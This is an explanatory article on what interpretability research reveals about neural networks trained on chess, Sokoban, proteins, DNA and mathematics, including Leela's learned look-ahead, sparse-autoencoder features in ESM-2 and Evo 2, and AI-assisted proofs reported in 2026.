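Chess programs traditionally plan by search. They try a move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, and score the positions they reach. They then work backwards from those scores, assuming that both players choose their best moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether Leela Chess Zero's network considers future moves when it plays without search.

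They took 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version of it doesn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The network processes each square separately, so the researchers could look at h4 for information about the rook's later move. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly in a way that changed the strong network's preferred move but hardly affected the weak one's. They then copied activations from the altered board to the original, one square and one layer at a time.

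The square where the player's next move would end was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most influential of the other squares, excluding the one altered on the board and the one where the first move ends.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. When Jenner and colleagues set this connection to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe could also identify the player's next move with 92% accuracy.

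*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this analysis to later moves. The earlier study reached the third move, counting both sides' moves, and Cruz found traces of the fifth and seventh. The traces were weaker for later moves, and probes for the seventh had low accuracy, though higher than on an untrained network. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. When he disrupted the squares that mattered for one line, the network often switched to the other, so it seems to evaluate more than one line.

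The evidence for look-ahead is strong in these puzzles, but it doesn't show that the network searches as a chess program does. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that the findings reveal an algorithm or a form of reasoning. A network that had learned many patterns in which a sacrifice prepares a particular follow-up might store information on the follow-up's square without comparing positions. Cruz's findings on alternative lines make the network's computation look somewhat more like search. But neither he nor Jenner and colleagues found a similarly large effect for the square of the opponent's reply, even though textbook search depends on replies. Probes do find information about the opponent's moves, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

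The choice of puzzles also affects the results. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. That share was 47% before the researchers selected the hard puzzles, and the effects were weaker when the squares differed. Cruz likewise found that different types of position depend on different attention heads. The network may therefore have several specialised mechanisms rather than one general procedure.

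### Solutions that the network discards

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann and colleagues read off the move that Leela's network would choose after each layer. They found many puzzles where the network has the right move at an intermediate layer but a wrong one in its final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves under otherwise similar criteria. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

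Look-ahead still seems to work in these positions. The square of the player's next move is again unusually important, and a probe can identify that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97.0% of cases, the network also estimates that the player has a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the one it chooses.

The discarded solutions are mostly forcing moves, and 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice. In about two thirds of the puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to its late layers, which favor cautious moves. When they shifted activations to counter this tendency, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the shift led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had previously solved.

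The training objective doesn't seem to be at fault. On the forgotten puzzles, the search that the network learns to imitate gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. Probably caution is a good habit in most games, and the network carries it over to rare positions where caution is wrong.

It's less certain that look-ahead produced all the discarded solutions. Intermediate layers favor checks and captures, and more than three quarters of the correct moves are checks, so a layer could choose the correct move without looking ahead. Sandmann and colleagues took the forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was clearly present and the correct move was still the first choice just before the last layer, then cut the connection that carries information back from the later move. The correct move lost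 first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest it stayed first, either because other connections also carry the information or because simpler preferences were enough.

Llama makes similar mistakes with months, often calculating the right sum and then naming the wrong month. Both networks can contain the method and still give a wrong answer.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse. The game is a good test of planning because boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible. One textbook planning method is bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. Each search then covers only about half the distance.

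In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had learned Sokoban by trial and error. "Model-free" means that the agent has no built-in simulation of the game in which to try out moves. The researchers could still read its plans from its activations and change its behaviour by altering those plans. The plans develop much like a search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) also identified planning inside a Sokoban agent, and Sandmann and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that such circuits affect what an agent does.

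The resemblance to bidirectional search is weaker evidence than the interventions. A textbook search keeps track of the positions it has explored and continues until it finds a complete solution or runs out of options. A network can extend a plan from both ends without doing either. But if changing the plan changes the agent's moves, the plan is part of how the agent chooses them, whether or not the process that produced it counts as search.

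## What protein and genome models learned about biology

Biologists understand proteins much less completely than people understand addition or Sokoban, whose rules people invented. A network trained on proteins could therefore represent something true that no expert has described. This makes an unfamiliar feature in such a network more interesting than one in a chess program, but also harder to check, because there may be nothing to compare it with.

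### Learning from hidden amino acids

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Biologists write it as a string with one letter for each amino acid. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. To train a protein language model, researchers usually hide some of the letters, and a transformer learns to predict them from the rest. *Integrating Protein Language Models with Multimodal Embeddings to Accelerate Function Prediction* puts the typical share of hidden letters at 15%. The hidden letters are the right answers, so nobody has to label the protein's shape, its function or the places where it binds other molecules.

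Protein sequences contain indirect evidence of features such as binding sites. If a mutation ruins an important binding site, the organism is less likely to have descendants, so the amino acids there vary little between related proteins. A network that recognises binding sites can therefore predict hidden amino acids more accurately. Biologists did not write these sequences, so a network's agreement with biologists' concepts is better evidence of convergence than it would be if the network were trained on human text.

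Some of this agreement appears in the attention heads of protein models. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that up to 63% of strong attention links connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. According to the review, this correlation doesn't prove that a model relies on structure to make its predictions.

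### Features that match a database

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) searched for a much wider range of concepts. They studied a small version of the protein model ESM-2 with six layers and 320 activations per amino acid in each layer. For each layer, a sparse autoencoder turned these activations into 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein descriptions. The concepts included binding sites, motifs (short recurring patterns) and domains (larger sections with a characteristic structure or function). They used 25,000 proteins to find matches and another 25,000 to confirm them.

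Simon and Zou counted a domain as found if a feature was active anywhere in it. One feature, for example, is active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. It was active in every such domain in the test, but its recall was only 0.011 when each amino acid was counted separately. Counting whole domains raised the recall to 1. They accepted a match if the F1 score was above 0.5 in both sets of proteins. This scoring is reasonable, but a feature that "matches" a domain may represent only a small part of it.

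| What the researchers compared with Swiss-Prot | Matches in the best layer | Different concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 2,548 of 10,240 | 143 |
| Single neurons | 46 of 320 | 15 |
| Sparse features after shuffling the model's weights | 0 | 0 |

(*From conservation scores to language models* gives the first figure as 2,309, with the same counts for neurons and concepts.)

When the model's weights were shuffled, the autoencoders still produced hundreds of features for individual amino acids, which are present in the input, but none for the biological concepts. So the features for those concepts depend on what the model learned in training.

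The comparison with neurons is less dramatic than it looks, because there are 32 times as many features as neurons, and the share that matched was 25% for features and 14% for neurons. Simon and Zou also rescaled each neuron's activation from its minimum to its maximum, so a neuron that marked a concept with strongly negative values would not count as a match. Cammarata's work on language models suggests that a neuron's positive and negative activations can have separate functions. The wider range of concepts matched by features is better evidence that the autoencoder made more of the model readable, though having more features also gave it more chances to match.

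Simon and Zou tested a few features by strengthening them and observing how the model's predictions changed. In collagen, every third amino acid is usually glycine, and three features respond to this pattern. The researchers gave the model a short sequence containing a glycine, with a hidden amino acid three places later. Strengthening one of these features only at the visible glycine raised the model's predicted probability of glycine at the hidden position. Strengthening features that respond to glycine in general did not. The model therefore uses the repeating pattern as a biochemist would expect, although this is a very simple concept.

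Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, studied a version of ESM-2 with 650 million parameters. Many of its features were narrower than the textbook concepts. The alpha helix, a common spiral shape, was split among separate features for the start of a helix, for helices buried inside the protein and for helices of a certain length. Other features were specific to one protein family, a group of proteins with a common ancestor. One responded strongly to the central helix of beta-lactamases but only weakly to similar helices in other proteins. Family-specific features were most common in the early and middle layers.

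Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, extended the method to the three-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, which the structure predictor ESMFold uses. According to MIT News, in *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, Gujral and colleagues expanded a representation of 480 neurons to about 20,000, then had Claude compare the results with each protein's known function, family and location in the cell. The comparison produces descriptions in plain English, but it can only connect a feature to something biologists have already recorded.

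### Missing labels and unexplained features

Fewer than 20% of the features Simon and Zou found across all layers match a Swiss-Prot label. The rest are not necessarily alien, because a feature can lack a match for several ordinary reasons.

Researchers used two features that matched known biological concepts to find missing labels in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature marks a particular amino acid in a motif called the Nudix box. Among the proteins that activated it strongly, only one had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, lists the motif for that protein. The second feature pointed to a protein with a missing label for the peptidase S1 domain, which InterPro also lists. InterPro's entries show only that the motif or domain is somewhere in the protein, but the amino acids around where each feature activated closely resemble those in the labelled examples.

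A more speculative case involves enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. A feature was active next to the labelled binding sites in one of these enzymes and at similar places in others without such labels. Simon and Zou suggest that the unlabelled enzymes bind the same molecules there, but nobody had tested this.

A concept can also be familiar to biologists without being labelled in Swiss-Prot. One feature responds to a helix built from repeating groups of six amino acids, a pattern the database doesn't annotate. To describe such features, Simon and Zou gave Claude examples of proteins that activated each one to different degrees. Claude then used its descriptions to predict how strongly new proteins would activate the features. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. The quality of a feature's description was almost unrelated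 to how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot (r = 0.11), so many unmatched features may be fairly easy to describe. However, Claude also received database information about the new proteins, and it predicted only the highest activation in each. It could have scored well by recognising a protein's family without identifying what the feature responds to within the protein.

Nobody can explain the remaining features. Adams and colleagues found one that helps predict whether a protein is located in a membrane, but it is mostly active on long runs of the amino acid alanine. They think the connection could reflect a bias in the data, a fault in the autoencoder or in ESM-2, or an undiscovered biological mechanism. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found features that respond to known sources of heat resistance in small antibodies,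 and also to amino acids that nobody had linked to it. These findings would need to be tested in experiments before they could count as discoveries.

### What a database can reveal

The share of features that match depends on the database as well as on the network. Biologists identify motifs by locating regions with the same function and aligning them, which is slow. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short motifs in animals, plants and other eukaryotes contained only about 350 of them in 2025. Simon and Zou also had to exclude concepts with too few examples in Swiss-Prot. A feature that perfectly detected a rare but well-known motif would therefore count as unmatched. If curators added that motif, the share of matching features would rise without any change in the network.

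The same problem affects claims about missing concepts. At least 290 of the 433 Swiss-Prot concepts had no matching feature. The small model may lack some of these concepts, and it may spread others over several features, each too narrow to pass the test.

Researchers can depend less on labels by starting from a measurement. Adams and colleagues fitted linear probes that used the sparse features to predict properties such as where in the cell a protein ends up, then examined the features with the largest weights. For proteins in the nucleus, these included features that respond to nuclear localisation signals, short patterns that let a protein enter the nucleus. Biologists already knew about these signals, but if they hadn't, they could have used the probe to work out where to look.

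A feature that predicts a biological property well may only be correlated with it. In an early layer, the best feature for predicting helices detected proline, an amino acid that often occurs where helices end. The best feature for predicting disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, responded to the start of the chain, where many proteins are disordered. Probes for heat resistance relied mostly on how common certain amino acids were. An unexplained feature might also turn out to be an uninteresting correlate.

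Experiments on mutated proteins offer a stronger test. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* took features that match biological labels and counted the positions at which a mutation silenced one. The higher the count, the more function the protein had lost in laboratory measurements, even though the features were trained without those measurements. Researchers could run the same test on unlabelled features. If silencing one also predicted a loss of function, that feature would probably represent something real, even if nobody could name it yet.

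Liu, Lei and colleagues argue in *ProtSAE* that features from ordinary sparse autoencoders often mix several concepts, so they use defined biological concepts to guide the training. This should make features easier to name, but it also steers the method towards concepts biologists already know.

### Exons and viral DNA in Evo 2

In *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026) trained Evo 2, a DNA model, on 9 trillion letters of DNA from organisms across the whole tree of life. Using sparse autoencoders, they found features for the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that a cell keeps in its working copy, and introns, the parts it cuts out. Other features respond to sites where proteins attach to DNA to control genes, and to structural elements of the proteins that genes encode. The features for protein structure are the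 most surprising, because the model was trained only on DNA.

All of these are human expert concepts, and so is the prophage, a virus's DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. One Evo 2 feature responds to prophages. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for prophage detection, tested this feature on its own genomes. In some it was active almost only in the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active mainly elsewhere. After the researchers grouped its activations into regions, it scored a Matthews correlation of 0.636 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), compared with 0.680 for a classifier they trained on Evo 2. That is impressive for a single feature that emerged without labels, but a few well-chosen genomes would have made it look more reliable than it is.

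Unlabelled features in genome models need similar caution. *From conservation scores to language models* points out that they may capture real patterns that nobody has documented, or biases in the training data such as the proportion of the letters G and C. Goodfire, which worked on interpreting Evo 2, said its attempts to steer the generated DNA with these features were at an early stage. Until such steering works reliably, most of the evidence consists of matches between features and known annotations.

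### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

The best-known attempt to learn something new from a biological model's features concerns Alzheimer's disease. The company Prima Mente trained a seven-billion-parameter model, Pleiades, on human DNA that included methylation, the chemical tags that help control genes. Blood contains short fragments of DNA, many from dying cells. Prima Mente then built a classifier on top of Pleiades to recognise Alzheimer's from blood samples, using data from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

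Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that nine sparse features accounted for most of this classifier's performance, and that all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected the classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's.

The researchers then built much simpler classifiers without Pleiades, using measurements that people can understand. They tested these on 25 people from a separate study. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5.

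| Measurements | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All of these | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The combined classifier scored only 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general.

With 25 people, the intervals are wide enough to overlap, so fragment length may not be better than methylation. The researchers also chose the 11 measurements in the first classifier from 2,478 candidates, using data from only 81 people. They kept only measurements that were useful in at least 90 of 100 resampled versions of the data, which reduces the risk of a chance result but can't correct for a bias in the whole group. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. The separate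 study used different samples and diagnostic methods, which makes this less likely. Larger tests were under way when Goodfire published the result.

Goodfire's website calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering such a model, but "major" seems premature. If the result holds up, it will be a good example of a network leading researchers to a connection they had overlooked, in this case between DNA fragment lengths and a disease. The network's concept was not alien, because cancer researchers already study fragment lengths. Fragments shorter than 147 letters, the length of DNA wound around each protein spool, were prominent among the selected measurements.

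### Statistics of evolution instead of physics

A network could have features for binding sites and helices without representing the forces that fold a protein. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other advantageous. The two positions therefore tend to change together over many generations, which biologists call coevolution. A model could learn these statistics and predict from them alone which amino acids touch.

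Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, found evidence that ESM-2 learns such statistics. They began with shortened proteins, which cells produce by leaving out part of a gene's message. One version of human myoglobin, for example, lacks two helices. The structure predictors ESMFold, OmegaFold and AlphaFold2 all predicted that the rest would keep almost exactly the same shape as in the full protein. That shape would expose water-repelling amino acids that the missing helices normally cover, so the shortened protein probably unfolds instead. The predictors made similar errors on many of the 18 shortened proteins tested, though Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody has measured the true shapes.

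To extract what ESM-2 had learned, they replaced each amino acid in a protein with each of the 20 kinds and recorded how the model's predictions changed at every other position:

$$J_{i,a,j,b} = f_{j,b}(x_{i\to a}) - f_{j,b}(x)$$

Here f is the model's score for amino acid b at position j, x is the original protein, and x with the subscript i→a is the same protein with amino acid a at position i. If changes at position 10 strongly affect the predictions at position 80, the model links the two positions. Zhang and colleagues combined the 400 numbers for each pair of positions into one score and corrected for positions that affect everything. In 1,431 proteins, 80% of the strongest links between distant positions were real contacts. A standard statistical model of coevolution, which needs a separate set of related proteins for each case, reached 67%. The links in larger versions of ESM-2 more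 closely resembled those in the standard model.

They also tested how much of a protein the model needs to see to predict a contact. They hid everything except two short segments that touch, then gradually revealed the amino acids next to them. For segments that lie close together in the chain, the model recovered half of the contacts once it had about 16 more amino acids on each side. Revealing neighbours was about three times as effective as revealing the same number of amino acids at random. The predicted contact often appeared suddenly. In one protein, the model predicted no contact between two helices when 13 neighbours were revealed on each side, but predicted the complete contact when 14 were revealed.

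This suggests that ESM-2 recognises pairs of motifs and looks up whether they usually touch. Calculating the forces in the whole chain would hardly work from such small pieces. Zhang and colleagues don't rule out that the model also recognises entire folds, but it doesn't need to. They estimate that storing the important coevolution statistics for all of the roughly 20,000 known protein families would take about 4 billion numbers. ESM-2 stops improving much at around 3 billion parameters, so its size is consistent with this explanation.

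As with the planetary orbits, accurate prediction did not require learning the underlying law. But coevolution is a human expert concept, and biologists used it to predict contacts long before protein language models existed. ESM-2 has therefore learned one expert explanation of protein structure but apparently not a deeper one. The sparse features fit this account well, since a model of evolutionary statistics would need to recognise motifs and protein families. The model may also lack a broader understanding of evolution. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* argues that predicting likely amino acids is different from working out how a set of proteins are related.

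### Molecules that stay when their binding site is gone

Newer structure predictors such as AlphaFold3 also predict where a small molecule, or ligand, attaches to a protein. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold3 places the ligand correctly about 81% of the time, and over 93% of the time when given the binding site. A traditional physics-based program that is also given the site is correct about 60% of the time.

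Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether co-folding predictors respond to changes that should prevent binding. They started with the protein CDK2 and its ligand ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. They replaced the 11 amino acids in contact with ATP and ran four predictors on the altered protein. They also simulated the physical forces to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound.

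| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | Probability of staying bound in the simulation | What the predictors did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four placed ATP in the site |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | All four left it in the site |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | Two left it in the site, two moved it partly |
| Amino acids with very different properties | 0% | All four left it in or near the site |

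The glycine replacements remove most of what holds ATP in place, but the simulation still shows considerable binding because ATP can attach to the protein's backbone and nothing blocks the site. The other two changes are therefore much better evidence. Some of the predicted structures contained overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. Masters and colleagues repeated the changes with AlphaFold3 on 285 protein–ligand pairs. Where AlphaFold3 had originally placed the ligand correctly, it kept the same placement more than half of the time after each kind of change.

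The predictors are somewhat sensitive to chemistry. When Masters and colleagues gave ATP an increasingly positive charge, which the binding site should repel, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of the molecule away. The researchers also added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which weakens its binding to an enzyme. AlphaFold3 gradually moved the glucose out of the binding site, while Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues count Chai-1's response as expected, but in their own simulation, glucose with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time.

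The predictors' inputs may be part of the problem. Most predictors first look up related proteins and known structures. Masters and colleagues think this search probably returns the same results after 11 replacements, so much of the input still describes the intact site. The training examples are also mostly complexes in which the ligand binds, so they teach a predictor little about when it doesn't. The failures show that the predictions don't reliably follow physics, but the networks may still represent some physics. To find out, researchers would have to look inside them, as Zhang and colleagues did with ESM-2.

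Predictions without reliable physics can still be useful. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* cites studies in which researchers found new ligands in similar number and of similar quality whether they used AlphaFold2's structures or experimental ones. In those searches, though, a separate physics-based program scored how well each molecule fitted.

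## Familiar and unfamiliar ideas in mathematical models

A biologist who finds an unexplained feature in a network needs an experiment to learn whether it reflects anything real, while a mathematician can try to find a proof. Small networks trained on mathematical data have led researchers to several statements that they could settle by proof. In 2026, large language models also produced hundreds of proofs. These raise a separate question, because the ideas in a model's written proof may differ from what the model represents internally.

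### A new quantity for knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Its signature is a whole number that can be calculated from a drawing of the knot. For most knots, the space around the loop also has a natural geometry, with a volume and other measurements. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies and colleagues suspected that these measurements were related to the signature, and trained a network to predict the signature from them. The network was right for about 78% of new knots, far better than chance.

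To find the connection, they used attribution, which measures how much a small change in each input affects the network's predictions. Three numbers mattered most, and all of them describe a thin tube around the knot. The complex number μ (two of the three numbers) records a trip once around the tube, and the real number λ records a trip along it. The mathematicians on the team combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

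$$\text{slope}(K)=\mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$$

Suppose λ = 10 and μ = 2 + i. Then λ/μ = 4 − 2i, so the slope is 4. The signature is usually close to half the slope, here about 2. The team first conjectured that the volume alone limits the gap between them, then constructed knots that break this rule. They went on to prove a corrected version:

$$|2\sigma(K)-\text{slope}(K)|\le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

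Here σ is the signature, c is a constant, and inj is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop.

The natural slope was new to mathematicians, but it's unclear whether the network represents it. Attribution identifies the inputs that matter, but people worked out how to combine them. Probing the network's activations for the slope would be a more direct test, but it would need a strong control because the slope is very simple to calculate from the inputs.

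### Lists of divisors and counts of ideals

The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeatedly taking remainders. For 84 and 60, the remainders are 24, 12 and 0, so the answer is 12. Charton trained small transformers on this task in *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) and found that they instead learn a list of numbers and answer with the largest one that divides both inputs.

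When the inputs are in base 10, the list at first contains products of 2s and 5s, such as 1, 2, 4, 5 and 10. For 84 and 60, the network answers 4 instead of 12. Divisibility by 4 depends only on a number's last two digits, but divisibility by 3 depends on all of them. Schoolchildren learn these rules too, so the method is familiar even though it isn't Euclid's. It also works better than one might expect, because about 61% of random pairs have no common divisor above 1, and the network correctly answers 1 for those.

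The length of the list depended on the training data. Networks trained on uniformly random pairs learned at most 38 of the possible answers up to 100. When Charton included more small numbers and more pairs with large common divisors, the networks learned as many as 91, still by adding entries to the list. He inferred this from inputs and outputs, so his account describes the networks' behaviour but not how they store the list.

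In *Machines Learn Number Fields, But How?*, Lee and Lee (2025) used machine learning models to identify the Galois group of a number field from a sequence of counts. A number field is the rational numbers with some roots of a polynomial added, and its Galois group describes which ways of swapping those roots preserve every equation between them. The nth count is the number of the field's ideals of size n, where ideals play the role that whole numbers play in ordinary factorisation. Lee and Lee used simple models such as decision trees, whose rules people can read directly, and these rules led them to new criteria, which they proved.

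Degree 4 shows why such criteria can exist. The fields considered have one of two possible groups, one like the rotations of a square and the other made of two independent swaps. The count for the square of a prime is zero for about half of all primes if the field has the first group, but never zero if it has the second, so a single zero shows that the field has the first group. For example, the field built from the fifth roots of 1 has the first group and no ideals of size 9, while the field built from the eighth roots has the second group and two ideals of that size. This test follows from the standard theory of how primes factorise, so the models' contribution was to show which counts were worth examining.

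### Words made of reflections

In *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026) started from a network's attention instead. Their group is infinite, whereas the networks that learned to combine card shuffles dealt with finite groups. It consists of all combinations of three reflections, a, b and c, in the sides of one triangle in a plane tiled with equilateral triangles. We can write any combination as a word in these letters and rewrite it using two rules. Two identical letters in a row cancel, and aba equals bab, with the same rule for the other pairs of letters.

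One symmetry can have several shortest words. For example:

abacb = **bab**cb = ba**cbc**

Each bold part is the result of one rewriting. The shortest words for this symmetry can begin with a or b and end with b or c. Mathematicians call the set of possible first letters the left descent set and the set of possible last letters the right descent set. The network had to predict both.

The network was a transformer with a single attention layer. Each input was a symmetry, written as the alphabetically first of its shortest words, up to 36 letters long. Grigsby and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 1,998 words and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was nearly 100% on both tasks in each of four runs. For the left set, 98% of the word beginnings in the test had also occurred in training, which makes the result less impressive. But with a different split, the network was also right about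 all 7,335 beginnings it hadn't seen. It did much worse on words that weren't the alphabetically first shortest word for their symmetry. On random words, test accuracy began to fall at five letters.

The researchers then looked at which letters the last position attends to. For the right descent set, it gave more weight to every second letter, counting back from the end. For the left set, 44% to 51% of its attention went to the first six letters, compared with 17% if it were spread evenly over all 36. Each pattern suggested a statement that they proved without the model's help.

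The first statement concerns any shortest word of at least two letters. Its last letter is always in the right descent set, and the only other letter that can be is the second-to-last. The second-to-last letter is in the set exactly when the word contains the same letter two places apart, with both occurrences an even number of places from the end. In abacb, the two a's are four and two places from the end, so c is in the set along with b. In abac, the two a's are three places and one place from the end, so the set contains only c.

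The rewriting above explains why the distances are even. Replacing aba with bab turns a repeat in the first and third positions into one in the third and fifth. A repeat can move along a word only two places at a time, so it can reach the end only if it starts an even number of places away.

The second statement is that the first six letters of the alphabetically first word determine the left descent set. Repeats can also move towards the start, so if the earliest suitable repeat came later in the word, moving it towards the start would at some point produce an alphabetically earlier word, which is impossible because the word is already alphabetically first. The argument leaves only the first five letters to check. This explains why a network trained with all the other letters hidden still scored nearly 100%, while test accuracy fell below 70% for a network trained with the first five hidden.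 Both networks were newly trained, so the results show that the information is in the first five letters, but not how the original network used it.

Grigsby and colleagues think experts probably know both statements, though they found neither in print. They also didn't extract the network's procedure or change its activations, so the network may not apply the parity rule at all. They used attention to decide where to look, much as researchers used attribution for knots. None of these studies found an idea that people couldn't grasp, but that is weak evidence about how common such ideas are, because a pattern that nobody manages to turn into a theorem is unlikely to become a paper.

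### Known ideas in new combinations

Large language models learn from human mathematics, so one would expect their proofs to use known ideas. In 2026, those ideas proved surprisingly powerful. OpenAI announced 377 results on October 6, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The most prominent concerns the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Both hypotheses restrict the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The further right a zero lies, the larger the irregularities. The Riemann hypothesis places all the zeros, apart from a well-understood family, on the vertical line with real part ½. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis only places them to the left of some vertical line with real part less than 1.

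The model's proof connects existing concepts, although mathematicians had long expected a proof of even this weaker statement to need new ones. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech described it to Quanta Magazine as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the techniques it uses, and both were among the number theorists who worked to understand the proof.

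This proof may not be typical of the hundreds released with it. It attracted attention partly because experts had unpacked it, and a proof is presumably easier to unpack if it resembles their own work. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes OpenAI's proofs as incomprehensible and impractically long. However, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers observed that an earlier result, OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, also relied on some highly non-trivial mathematics by people. He did not think any person should get credit for the solution itself.

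On November 20, mathematicians working with AI announced three more results. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists them by how well people understand them. The first two show that solutions of standard equations for fluids can break down in finite time. The result for the Euler equations, which ignore friction within the fluid, has a human-readable proof. The write-up for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, still needs work, but the strategy is clear and is one of the approaches experts expected. The strategy is to build an approximate solution numerically, then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. The third result, on the Riemann hypothesis, is by far the least understood.

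### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The proof also covers a family of related functions. He released it without a readable paper, as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof came from months of expert-guided work, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Some of the proof's ideas are therefore Alpöge's.

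*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate limits certain sums over primes to little more than √x, throughout ranges of x that start arbitrarily far out. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would make the sums exceed this limit, so there is none. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either, and all of them must lie on it.

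The plan for the estimate comes from Stepanov's proof of an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a function that vanishes several times at each one. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, so if it vanishes m times at every solution, there can be at most D/m solutions. Repeated vanishing has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so the new proof replaces it with chains of about √x theta lifts, or a thousand when x is a million. A theta lift is a standard way to turn one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another, but using so many in a row seems to be the surprising part.

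Other early accounts also emphasise known mathematics. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which connects number theory with automorphic forms. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Tao had said in March that the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas, and so far the proof looks more like a new connection.

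In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure this breadth by automatically sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had the widest spread, equivalent to 12 fields used equally, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. This is weak evidence, as Zador, who isn't a mathematician, admits. The sorting relies on the names of files and results, and a very long proof has more opportunities to draw on many fields.

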